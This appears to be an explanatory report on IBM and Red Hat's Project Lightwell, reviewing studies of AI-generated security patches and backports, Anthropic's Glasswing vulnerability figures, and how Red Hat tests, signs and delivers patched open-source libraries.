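PortGPT's failures show what an engineer would have to look for in review. In CVE-2021-4197, the old kernel had the same weakness in a second function, which the newer kernel no longer contained. PortGPT fixed the first function but left the second vulnerable. In another case, one hunk jumped to a section of code that a later hunk was supposed to add. PortGPT adapted the two hunks separately, and they no longer matched.

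PortGPT's most worrying failure involved CVE-2022-41720, a flaw in the Go programming language. The original patch changed a function that the old version lacked, so PortGPT concluded that the old version needed no fix. In fact, the developers had added the function first and then changed it. The paper advises users to treat PortGPT's patches as suggestions and review them by hand.

### An independent test on newer patches

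In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared five tools on C and C++ code under the same rules. On 600 cases from the tools' own published datasets, every tool they tested scored lower than its creators had reported. PortGPT scored 81% instead of 89%, TSBPort 76% instead of 88%, and Mystique 15% instead of 92%.

Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. A backport counted only if every changed function in every file matched the developers' version or passed a close review. This standard can reject a correct patch that is written differently, so the lower scores do not prove the earlier ones were wrong.

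PortGPT then solved about 66% of 634 cases from 2024 onwards, chosen to reduce the chance that the answers were in the models' training data. It solved 85% of the identical patches but 24% of the restructured ones. It solved 26% of the patches that touched more than five files, compared with 74% of those confined to one. No tool solved any patch of more than 500 changed lines.

In a sample of 120 failed attempts on renamed or restructured code, 45% produced patches that were empty, malformed or in the wrong place. Another 39% changed one part of the program but missed others that had to change with it. For example, a Linux change passed a new setting inside a data structure that GrapheneOS, a phone operating system with its own version of the kernel, did not have, so the backport had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions. PortGPT changed two places in a header file, one of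 them incorrectly, and none of the eight in the implementation code.

About 7% of the sampled failures compiled but behaved wrongly. For 45 cases, the researchers could run both the developers' tests and an attack on the flaw. Using GPT-4o, PortGPT passed both in 36 cases, and SWE-agent, a general coding agent, passed both in 17. When the researchers gave PortGPT the test results and let it revise its failed patches on the harder cases, its total rose to 37. They warn that these 45 cases do not represent the full set.

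### Results on Java, Python and JavaScript libraries

The kernel is a poor stand-in for the insurer's Java libraries, and BackportBench is a closer one. Zhong and colleagues searched 37,284 vulnerability records and confirmed 619 backports that met their criteria, which included released code and updated tests. In 74% of them, the fix was identical to the original or differed only in location. They turned 202 of the backports, from twelve packages, into tasks that a computer can run and score: 112 in Python, 67 in Java and 23 in JavaScript.

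In each task, a system gets the original patch and the code of both versions. It succeeds if the tests that detect the flaw now pass and the tests that passed before still do. SWE-agent, or its extension for Java and JavaScript, did best with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It solved 71% of all tasks, including 91% of those in Python, 46% in Java and 43% in JavaScript. The researchers suggest that the gap between languages may come from their complexity or the nature of the tasks. Many of the backports predate the models' training, so some models may have seen the answers.

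In 43 of the 67 Java tasks, the fix needed no adaptation, so copying the original patch should have been enough, yet the agent solved only 23 of those 43. A sensible system would try a plain copy first and call the model only if that failed. Finding the right files was also part of the problem. GPT-5 solved 63% of the Java tasks when it was given the files to change, but 45% when it worked as an agent and had to find them.

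Systems also failed in different ways. In 64% of SWE-agent's failures with Claude Sonnet 4, its patch left existing functions working but did not pass the tests for the flaw. Mystique solved 42% of the Java tasks, and in 74% of its failures it fixed the flaw but broke something else. Zhong and colleagues think this is because Mystique works on one function at a time and misses how the others depend on it. Earlier studies that only compared a patch with the developers' version would not have measured that damage directly.

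The next table shows the library results alongside PortGPT's. The studies used different models and scoring rules, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Test | Identical | Moved only | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortGPT, older kernel patches | 100% | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| PortGPT, its developers' 146 harder patches | not included | 100% | 78% | 44% |
| PortGPT, Yang and colleagues' newer patches | 85% | 74% | 49% | 24% |
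| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, all libraries | 69% | 76% | 10 of 12 | 20 of 32 |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Java only | 23 of 43 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 13 |

PortGPT's scores fall steadily as the fix needs more adaptation. The library scores follow a less clear order, and some of the groups are very small. But restructured code is also hard in Java, where the agent solved 5 of 13 such tasks.

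### What carries over to Lightwell

IBM and Red Hat have not said that they use PortGPT or any of these other systems, so the research does not show how Lightwell's engine works. It does make the basic idea plausible. A model with access to a project's history and a compiler can draft many backports within minutes, for less than a dollar each, and some of those drafts are good enough for the Linux kernel.

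The Java scores are a worse sign for Lightwell because Java is one of the two languages it covered at launch. However, those scores come from models released in 2025, and a newer model might do better.

Lightwell's requests may also be harder than the benchmark tasks. BackportBench contains only backports that a project's own developers chose to make, and 92% of the 619 changed the same files as the original fix. Developers made fewer backports that needed restructuring, and those took longer. A company that pays for a backport may well need one that the developers decided was too much work. Backporting the Spring4Shell fix to the insurer's 5.3.17 would be easy, but a company still on Spring 4 would need a bigger change.

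If a Java library needed the same fix in 20 versions and the agent succeeded 46% of the time, about eleven of the patches would be wrong or missing. Neighbouring versions are often similar, so an engineer who corrected one patch could probably reuse it for several others. But someone would first have to find out which patches had failed, and passing the available tests does not prove that a patch is correct.

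## May 2026: the announced design, and how flaws are found and ranked

On 22 May 2026, six days before IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell, Anthropic published the first results of Project Glasswing. In this programme, which began in April, about 50 organisations use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers get an equally capable model. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

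IBM and Red Hat explained the need for Lightwell by citing a figure from those results, but most of that figure was a projection. In the announcement, Red Hat wrote that Mythos Preview had "identified nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source software.

### How Anthropic arrived at 3,900

The calculation appears in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Security researchers, nearly all from six outside firms, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real, and that 1,094 were both real and serious enough to count as high or critical. Anthropic applied that last share, 62.4%, to the full 6,202:

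`6,202 × 1,094 ÷ 1,752 ≈ 3,873`

People had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. The figure of 3,900 assumes that the other 4,450 candidates will be confirmed at the same rate. If the researchers began with the most convincing cases, the true number would be lower. Ashley (2026), in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source Supply*, was more careful than IBM and wrote that the model was "on track" to reach 3,900.

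Far fewer of these flaws had been fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, the people who run open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Anthropic expected more patches soon, since maintainers usually get 90 days before the details of a flaw become public. It had probably also missed some patches released without a public notice. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

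Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard that counts flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied its totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
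| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported new flaws faster than maintainers fixed old ones. The 90-day period no longer explains the backlog. Every flaw reported by 22 May was more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch. The real share is uncertain, partly because Anthropic may have missed patches. Anthropic also found that many of its reports were duplicates and removed them from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

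The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he thought it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic argued that publishing details early would help attackers. By November it had published about a hundred CVE records for flaws whose waiting period was over. For each of thousands of others, it had posted a hash, a digital fingerprint of the written finding that anyone can check against the details once they are published. This answers part of the objection, but outsiders still can't judge the findings that remain secret.

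The reports also vary in quality. By November, outside firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes already-reported bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

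The Glasswing figures are only indirect evidence for a service that starts with Java libraries. Most of the CVEs on the November dashboard are memory errors in programs written in C or C++, such as the network analyser Wireshark and the encryption library wolfSSL. Java's design prevents most such errors. Java code has other weaknesses, such as the permission flaw in the insurer's copy of Spring. The companies' own search later found more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, as IBM reported in October, but nobody could have predicted that number from the figure of 3,900.

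### From Mythos to Lightwell

Ashesh Badani of Red Hat told The Stack that Lightwell grew out of the upheaval Mythos caused in the security industry, which led customers to ask Red Hat to cover more than its own products.

The figure of 3,900 came out only six days before the announcement, and eleven financial companies were already working with IBM and Red Hat by then, so it cannot have started the project. IBM also had its own access to Glasswing, which it announced on 19 May (IBM, 2026). The figure was useful mainly as a public argument for what the companies were already planning.

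The argument for Lightwell is that AI has made flaws much quicker to find but not much quicker to fix. In CSO Online's *IBM and Red Hat want to become the 'security clearinghouse'* (2026), Badani says Lightwell is for "all the steps" after someone finds a bug. A fix has to reach the upstream project, then that project's community, and then the companies that use the software. Anthropic's figures support him, and so does its experience with companies that fix their own code. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they did not have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

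Lightwell can avoid some of that waiting by shipping a fix before the upstream project has accepted it. But 88% of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard have no known fix to adapt, so Lightwell's engineers have to write one, which is harder than backporting.

### What IBM and Red Hat announced on 28 May

The two companies announced a $5 billion commitment, more than 20,000 engineers and a "trusted enterprise clearinghouse" for open-source security. The clearinghouse would be an intermediary between companies and the open-source projects whose code they use. Companies could report flaws to it in confidence and receive tested patches, and it would pass the fixes to the upstream projects.

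The eleven early adopters were the card networks Visa and Mastercard, Royal Bank of Canada and eight American banks: JPMorganChase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY and State Street. TheCUBE Research's *IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell* notes that such firms use a lot of open-source software, face strict regulators and can afford a subscription. They are also among IBM's best mainframe customers.

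Ashley considers their participation perhaps the strongest point in Lightwell's favour, because banks with large security teams would not hand over this work without a good reason. Ashley's employer, the Futurum Group, discloses that it does business with companies named in the article. The banks' interest suggests that the problem is real, but it could not show that Lightwell solves it, because the project was still in its design phase, according to CSO Online. Badani told the magazine that there had already been an "onslaught of incoming requests" but gave no number.

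IBM also said that it uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and has "deep expertise" in over 10,000 of them, but it did not promise to patch all those packages for customers. The catalogue at the July launch had about 6,500 packages, roughly a tenth of the number IBM said it uses.

Java libraries built with Maven came first because, according to IBM, that is where regulated industries most need fixes to pinned versions. Python, JavaScript and Go were to follow. Lightwell would work from configuration files such as `pom.xml`, which lists the libraries a Java application uses. The insurer could therefore get a patched spring-core without showing anyone its claims application's code.

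### Where the money and the engineers come from

Badani told CSO Online that the 20,000 engineers would come from the existing staff of IBM and Red Hat, and that the companies would add to the teams as needed. Readers could easily take the announcement to mean that IBM was hiring 20,000 people, since it contrasted the two companies with others that "are using AI to reduce technical headcount". The product page now refers to 20,000 "dedicated" engineers, which could give the same impression.

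Neither company has said how much time these engineers spend on Lightwell, so the 20,000 could include people who review one Java patch a month as well as people who work on it full time. Many of them may be doing much the same work as before, since Red Hat's staff already maintained open-source packages and backported fixes to them.

Badani said the $5 billion would pay for AI tools and internal infrastructure, but heise's *IBM and Red Hat* noted that the companies gave no detailed breakdown. They also set no period for spending the money. If it had to cover salaries as well, it would come to $250,000 per engineer, enough for perhaps a year of full-time work at American rates. Spread over ten years, it would be $500 million a year for everything. Without a period or a breakdown, the sum is of little use for estimating how many patches Lightwell can produce.

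Ashley sees the clearinghouse as a way to share costs. Thousands of companies now check and fix the same flaws separately, and a clearinghouse could do the work once and divide the bill among its members. This works better when many members run the same version of a library than when each needs a different one.

### What AI does and what engineers do

In the announcement, IBM and Red Hat said AI would validate and test fixes across a very large amount of code. Engineers, "augmented by advanced AI capabilities", would have a longer list of tasks. The table combines that list with press accounts of the design.

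| Task | AI | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for unknown flaws | Examines open-source code | Run the search |
| Review, triage and prioritization | Helps to process large numbers of reports | Carry out the review |
| Writing and backporting patches | Supports the engineers, in ways the companies did not specify | Develop the patches |
| Testing | Validates and tests fixes | No separate role announced |
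| Release | Supports the engineers, in ways the companies did not specify | Build and publish the packages |
| Work with upstream projects | No separate role announced | Help to maintain the projects |

Press accounts differed on who would write the patches. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Red Hat launch $5B Project Lightwell to boost open-source security* (2026) says engineers would use AI to find flaws, then develop and backport the patches themselves. StorageReview's *IBM and Red Hat Launch $5B Project Lightwell, Join Anthropic's Project Glasswing* says AI would also support the patch work. heise describes AI agents that analyse problems largely on their own and start repairs independently. The companies had announced only a "goal" of using IBM's agentic methods, so readers in May could not tell whether a model would draft patches or only help engineers write them.

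The companies could save the most labour on triage. Anthropic's process gives an idea of the work involved. A researcher first reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and then writes a detailed report for the maintainers. By November, outside firms had done this for 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced, or about 17%. Anthropic says this human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. For Lightwell, someone also has to find out which older versions contain the flaw.

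Judging by Mythos Preview's results in May, a model doing the triage alone would make too many mistakes. People checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 165 were not valid, and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. If Lightwell had set its priorities from those ratings, more than a third of the findings it treated as urgent would not have been. Anthropic's figures cover only findings the model rated high or critical, so they don't measure how many serious flaws it rated too low.

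If one model writes both a patch and the test for it, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the patch will pass. theCUBE's analysts wanted to know two things the announcement did not cover: how Lightwell would catch false alarms, missed flaws and invented results, and what evidence customers would get that a fix had been tested properly.

### How a flaw reaches Lightwell

Many flaws arrive as public CVEs, of which there were almost 50,000 in 2025. If the upstream project has already described and fixed a flaw, like the one in the insurer's spring-core, Lightwell's engineers would need to confirm that it exists in a customer's version and adapt the fix. They would have to work quickly, because attackers can also read the public notice and compare the code before and after the fix.

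The second source is the companies' own search with AI. A flaw found this way is secret at first, so it poses less immediate danger, but it has no fix yet and the companies may not be sure it is real. They have to tell the maintainers without telling everyone else. According to StorageReview, IBM reports its findings under Glasswing privately to the affected projects and vendors, so that they can prepare and check a patch before the flaw becomes public.

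Customers can also report flaws. A bank with access to Mythos might scan one of its applications and find an unknown flaw in a library several steps down the dependency tree. The bank may not know the maintainers and may not want to reveal which version it runs. Under the May plan, it could report the flaw to the clearinghouse, which would verify it and deal with the upstream project. IBM and Red Hat later made this part of the higher subscription.

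Lightwell can receive more than one report of the same flaw. Two banks might report it in the same week, while IBM's own search finds it in a different version and describes it differently. theCUBE's analysts asked what would happen in such cases, and Anthropic's duplicates show that this is a practical problem even for a single organisation. If Lightwell's staff do not notice that the reports match, they may work on the same patch twice or underestimate how many customers have the flaw.

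### How Red Hat decides what to fix first

Red Hat has since published its criteria for the Network subscription. Under its *Scope of Coverage*, it provides patches "at Red Hat's discretion based on vulnerability severity, exploitability, and ecosystem impact" and promises fixes only for "high priority" vulnerabilities.

For severity, the policy refers to Red Hat's usual four levels, from Low to Critical. It does not define the other two criteria. Exploitability presumably means how easily attackers can use a flaw and whether they are already doing so. Ecosystem impact presumably means how much other software depends on the library. Severity and exploitability overlap, since Red Hat's severity levels already account for how hard an attack is. But it is useful to assess exploitability separately, because most of the flaws that attackers used against Red Hat's products in 2021 were rated Moderate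 or Low.

The following example is an illustration. The flaws and numbers are invented, and the order is one reasonable reading of the criteria.

| Flaw | Severity | Exploitability | Ecosystem impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in an image library | Critical: an attacker can take over a server by uploading a picture | Works with default settings, but there are no known attacks | 40,000 packages depend on it |
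| B, in a login library | Moderate: an attacker can get past the login, but only in an unusual configuration | Attackers are already using it | 6,000 packages depend on it |
| C, in a spreadsheet library | Important: a user can shut down the service with a prepared file | The attacker needs an account, and there are no known attacks | 30 packages depend on it |

By severity alone, the order would be A, C, B. With all three criteria, B moves ahead of C because attackers are already using it and far more software depends on its library. A probably stays first, since it does the most damage and is easy to exploit. There is also a case for putting B first, because it already has victims while A's are hypothetical. The policy gives no weights for the criteria that would decide between the two.

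A customer may need a different order. Suppose the insurer uses the spreadsheet library in a public website where anyone can open an account, and doesn't use the other two libraries. C is then the only flaw that matters to the insurer, even though it comes last in the general ranking. theCUBE's analysts likewise say that a flaw that looks serious in theory may be irrelevant in one company's systems and catastrophic in another's.

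Ranking the flaws also doesn't determine which versions to fix first. If flaw A affects 20 versions of the image library, Red Hat could patch all 20 before starting on flaw B. Or it could patch the five most popular versions, move on to B, and return to the other 15 later. The second plan would probably protect more customers sooner, but customers on unusual versions would wait longer, and they may have the most trouble upgrading. The published criteria do not cover this choice, or whether a flaw that is easy to fix can be patched before higher-ranked ones.

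### What was still undecided in May

IBM and Red Hat did not name the AI models that Lightwell would use. Badani mentioned models from the leading AI laboratories alongside the companies' own tools. IBM could use Mythos Preview as a Glasswing member, and the announcement referred to lessons from Glasswing and from OpenAI's Trust Access for Cyber programme. This does not establish that Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would run in the commercial service. The choice of models affects quality, and it may also matter to a bank that wants to know which outside firms can see its vulnerability reports.

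theCUBE's analysts counted twelve categories of planned coverage in the announcement, from Linux and Java to AI frameworks, and asked which ones customers would get on the first day. They also asked what "deep expertise" meant for any particular package. CSO Online partly answered them by reporting that Java would come first, but there was no list of libraries or versions yet.

The companies also did not say how soon a customer would get a fix for a critical flaw, or who would be liable if a patch broke something. The later *Scope of Coverage* sets no time limits. Red Hat had not decided how long non-customers would wait for fixes to go upstream. Badani told The Stack that Red Hat had to give customers time to install a patch, but that a longer wait gives attackers more time to discover the flaw. Regulators in different industries have their own requirements, and the right delay depends partly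 on how fast customers can learn to patch.

If maintainers were slow to accept a fix, Red Hat would have to keep maintaining it alone. Badani said the company did not want to own forks, which are separately maintained versions of a project, so he expected Red Hat to become more active in some projects. Under the later policy, Red Hat maintains its own fix until the upstream project accepts a suitable one, so it may end up with something close to a fork of a neglected library.

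It was least clear who would set the priorities. Badani expected to have two kinds of contract, a "read-only mode" for customers who only wanted patches and a higher tier for those who paid more and would help decide which packages Lightwell covered. He did not know how many places the higher tier would have, or how many would go to industry bodies, such as those representing banks. Eleven financial companies were already shaping the design, which gave libraries that matter to large banks an obvious advantage over those that matter mostly to hospitals or small manufacturers.

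## July 2026: how a fix is written, tested and signed

When Lightwell went on sale on 8 July 2026, IBM said its patches came from a "remediation engine", the companies' name for a pipeline of AI models, automated tests and human review. IBM said the engine was "already live and operating at scale". It combines engineers with "frontier and open AI models" (the most capable models from the leading laboratories, and models that anyone can download). IBM and Red Hat could run a downloaded model on their own machines, so a bank's vulnerability report would not have to go to another company. But they have not said which models they use for which tasks.

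Red Hat says in *Patch delivery lifecycle*, a documentation page for the Network subscription, that it uses "automated AI-assistance for patch generation". It promises that every AI-generated patch goes through "strict automated testing and human validation before distribution". Andrew Brown of Red Hat instead says that AI handles "the high-volume triage", while changing the code takes "experienced human judgment". Both descriptions could be accurate if a model writes a first draft and an engineer reworks it. If the engineer only approves the draft, Brown's description overstates the engineer's role.

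IBM and Red Hat have not disclosed:

- which models write the patches, and whether the same models also write the tests
- how many patches begin as AI drafts
- how many drafts the engineers reject or rewrite
- whether a reviewer reads the whole patch or mainly looks at the test results
- whether the reviewer has to know the library, and whether a second person has to agree
- how many patches Red Hat has had to correct after release

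The rejection rate would be especially useful. If engineers rejected a third of the drafts, customers would know that the models still make many mistakes and that reviewers catch at least some of them. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect excellent drafts or hasty reviewers.

### Testing before or after release

Red Hat's documentation page lists six steps in the life of a patch:

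1. **Onboarding:** the customer connects its build tools to Red Hat's repository.
2. **Distribution:** Red Hat publishes the signed package there.
3. **Validation:** Red Hat tests the package for regressions and compatibility.
4. **Deployment:** the customer's build tools download the package.
5. **Upstream contribution:** Red Hat submits the patch to the original project.
6. **Disclosure:** Red Hat makes the vulnerability and the patch public.

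In this order, Red Hat would publish a package before testing it, and a customer's build tool could download the untested package. The note about AI on the same page puts testing and human validation before distribution. The note is probably right, because it addresses the order directly, while the list looks like a loose overview that omits writing the patch. Still, customers may use this page to decide how much testing to do themselves. Red Hat could remove the contradiction by swapping steps 2 and 3.

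The later article *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) lists seven steps in the Clearinghouse subscription, from a customer's report to the finished package. Red Hat assesses the flaw, writes the patch, coordinates it with the upstream project, builds the package and signs it. The list has no separate step for testing, so it does not settle the matter.

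### Four checks and what they miss

Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on AI repair agents, describes the usual ones: compile the patched program, try to reproduce the vulnerability, and run the program's tests. A plausible patch can still be wrong. For example, it might stop an attack by removing an important function without fixing the cause.

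The table covers the main checks that Lightwell could run on a patch that compiles.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | What Red Hat documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream test suite | The functions that the tests cover still work | The flaw itself, and damage to code that the tests do not cover | Tests for "upstream regression", without details |
| Test that reproduces the flaw | A known attack no longer works | Other ways to exploit the same flaw | Nothing |
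| Interface compatibility | Other programs can still call the library | Functions that keep their names but behave differently | Tests for "compatibility", which it does not define |
| Human review | The patch removes the cause and suits the older code | Whatever the reviewer does not know or has no time to examine | Human validation of AI-generated patches, without details |

Red Hat documents no test that checks whether a patch fixes the flaw, only tests that the software's existing behaviour is preserved. It may well run tests for the flaw, since a security team would normally want them, but it does not promise them to customers.

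The omission matters because the upstream tests can't show whether a patch fixes the flaw. Suppose Red Hat patches the permission flaw CVE-2025-41249 in the insurer's spring-core 5.3.17. Spring's developers wrote the tests for that version years before they published the flaw. They released the library with the flaw in it, so the tests evidently did not detect it, and a patch that changed nothing would pass them too.

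An engineer could catch a useless patch by writing a tiny application with a permission mark in a generic parent class and checking whether Spring finds the mark. The test should fail with the original library and pass with the patched one. Running it on the original library is important because a badly written test might pass on both.

Engineers often have to write these tests themselves. *cve bench*, a set of 20 repair tasks for AI, was meant to use the maintainers' own tests, but many fixes came with none. Claude Sonnet then wrote tests from the public notice, the old code and the fix, and *cve bench* checked each test by running it on both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Lightwell could do the same for a backport, but not for a flaw that the companies have just discovered, because no fixed version exists yet.

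A bad patch can pass even a test that reproduces the flaw. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose `range()` function returns the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty list as the second endpoint, crashed PHP because the function treated the inputs as text. One possible patch raises an error if either input is not text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, and other programs can still call the function the same way.

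But the patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`. PHP should accept that call and convert the `'0'` to a number. An application that relied on the conversion would break after the security update. PHP's developers wrote a narrower fix and added a test for this case, which their version passes and the cruder patch fails.

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs, each with a test that the developers had added alongside their fix. In good conditions, patches written by AI models often stopped the known attack, but they still scored low on the developers' tests. Newer models scored only slightly higher. A patch that fails such a test may still be secure, as the PHP example shows, but it may be unsuitable for a system that its owner doesn't want to change.

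Lightwell has an advantage here when it backports an existing fix. If the upstream developers added a test, Red Hat's engineers can adapt it to the old version along with the patch.

People can catch some of what the tests miss. For *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), three volunteers with experience in software engineering or security examined patches that had passed the automatic checks. Several of the tools compared work by trying many small changes to the code. Each of these tools had produced 20 to 27 patches that passed the checks, and the volunteers judged 15 to 22 of them wrong. Some wrong patches from the study's own AI tool added an incomplete safety check, which stopped the known attack but did not do everything the developers' fix did.

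### How often a bad patch passes the tests

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested patches that a Google Gemini Flash model wrote for 64 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. The model wrote five patches for each vulnerability, but one run failed, leaving 319. Al-Maamari compiled each patch, ran an attack on the flaw, and ran the project's full test suite.

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
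| Flaw fixed, all tests pass | 79 | 24.8% |
| Still exploitable, but all tests pass | 33 | 10.3% |
| Still exploitable, and some tests fail | 164 | 51.4% |
| Flaw fixed, but some tests fail | 1 | 0.3% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Compiling the patches and running the project's tests would have eliminated 207 of them. Of the 112 that remained, 33 (about three in ten) were still exploitable, and a pipeline that tested only for regressions would have released them.

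The results also depended on the type of flaw. The model fixed 45% of the endless loops it worked on, but none of the flaws in which a program fails to check its input properly. Test results were unusually misleading for permission flaws, the insurer's problem. Ten of the 20 patches for them passed the project's tests, but seven of those ten left the flaw exploitable. The sample is small, probably covering only four vulnerabilities.

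Lightwell should do better than the model Al-Maamari tested, which got one short prompt, could not test or revise its work, and did not see the developers' fix. A backporting system starts with that fix, although the BackportBench results show that an agent can still leave the flaw unfixed.

A larger study used stronger models on harder flaws. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password-management company 1Password, reports on 6,480 patches by OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities, including one in Spring AI, that needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. They used nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. They also used three working arrangements, some of which gave the model a tool for testing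 its patch. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the developers' patch.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the application behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. Most of these left at least one route to the flaw open. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 2.3% fixed the old flaw but introduced a new one, and 2.2% introduced a new one without fixing the old one.

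More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixes were also fragile. In the Spring AI case, an attacker could send text that the program would run as a command. Both models often disabled particular characters in that text, which stopped the attack they had seen. A sound fix switches to a restricted component for running the text, which also blocks other harmful input.

These figures probably overstate the failure rate for a service like Lightwell. The flaws were deliberately difficult, and the models worked with default settings and cost limits. 1Password acknowledges criticism that these constraints may have held the models back. But even with correct guidance, only 31% of the patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong, so bad information was not the main cause of failure.

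The grading was also partly automatic. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, explains that each model graded its own patches and the other model's. The researchers averaged the grades and flagged disagreements for people to examine. If both models misunderstood a flaw in the same way, their grades could agree and still be wrong.

The models in 1Password's test could not use the developers' patch, so the results are more relevant to Lightwell's newly discovered flaws than to its backports. The companies have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and for those, somebody at IBM or Red Hat had to decide what a complete fix was.

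A backport can also copy the mistakes of the original fix. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives three examples from popular Python libraries. The developers of PyYAML, which reads configuration files, released an incomplete fix in 2020, and attackers could still run code through the library. Pillow, an image library, and Django, a web framework, also needed new CVEs after incomplete fixes. An exact backport of the first PyYAML fix would have passed any comparison with the upstream patch but left the library vulnerable.

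AI-written changes can also introduce new flaws. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) examined AI fixes for problems that users had reported on GitHub. A model working alone introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. Agents also introduced many, particularly when they had more freedom. New vulnerabilities were more common in patches that changed more files or added more code. Most backports of a single security fix are small, which should reduce the risk, but the difficult ones are larger.

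Good results are possible when people stay involved. OpenAI and its partners started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to repair open-source software. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that maintainers had already accepted 37 of the firm's patches and counts 64 public proposals in all. Those patches include new tests and features, so 37 is not the number of vulnerabilities fixed. Mierczuk and colleagues also use two patches from the initiative to illustrate the limits of AI patching. Acceptance by maintainers is still a better sign than a clean test run, because maintainers know what their code should do. Lightwell, however, may release a patch before the maintainers have seen it.

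### What a signature proves

Once a patch is ready, Red Hat builds the library, signs it and supplies it with an SBOM and a provenance attestation.

In its *Get started* guide, Red Hat gives the build standard as SLSA Level 3. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public standard for protecting software against tampering. Confidential Containers (2025), an open-source project, summarises the levels for builds as follows:

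| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package | Against mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build service with stronger defences | Against tampering during the build |

Konflux's *Inspecting provenance and attestations* explains that at Level 3 the build service has to keep builds separate and make the records hard to forge. The separation should prevent an attacker who controls another build on the same service from inserting malicious code into spring-core while it compiles. If the attacker instead replaces the finished file on its way to the insurer, the signature will no longer match. These protections benefit a company that would otherwise download a library from a public repository without knowing who built it.

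None of this shows that the patch works. If an engineer approves a fix that closes only one of two routes to a flaw, Red Hat's system will still build it, record its origin and sign it. The insurer can verify every record and still be open to attack. A trusted supplier can make this kind of mistake, as Red Hat did when its auditing patch introduced the OpenSSH flaw.

Of Lightwell's two repositories, Remediated contains patched libraries and Validated contains libraries that match the upstream release. The Validated libraries meet the same Level 3 standard and come with an SBOM and a signed record. If the insurer took spring-core 5.3.17 from the Validated repository, it would get a library of known origin that still had the flaw. "Validated" here refers to where the code came from, although on the lifecycle page Red Hat uses "validation" to mean testing.

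Customers can inspect the records. Red Hat's page *Get help with the Lightwell Network* says that, for Java, the component list and provenance record are in the same directory as the library. Red Hat also offers vulnerability data for its patched Java libraries. The page does not mention test reports or the name of a reviewer. These records do not answer the question theCUBE's analysts asked in May about what proof of testing customers would receive.

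IBM says members get the source code. The insurer's developers could compare the patched code with the original 5.3.17 and with Spring's own fix, and write a test for the flaw. That would be a much stronger check than verifying the signature, but it would take up some of the time the subscription is supposed to save.

### From 6,500 packages to millions

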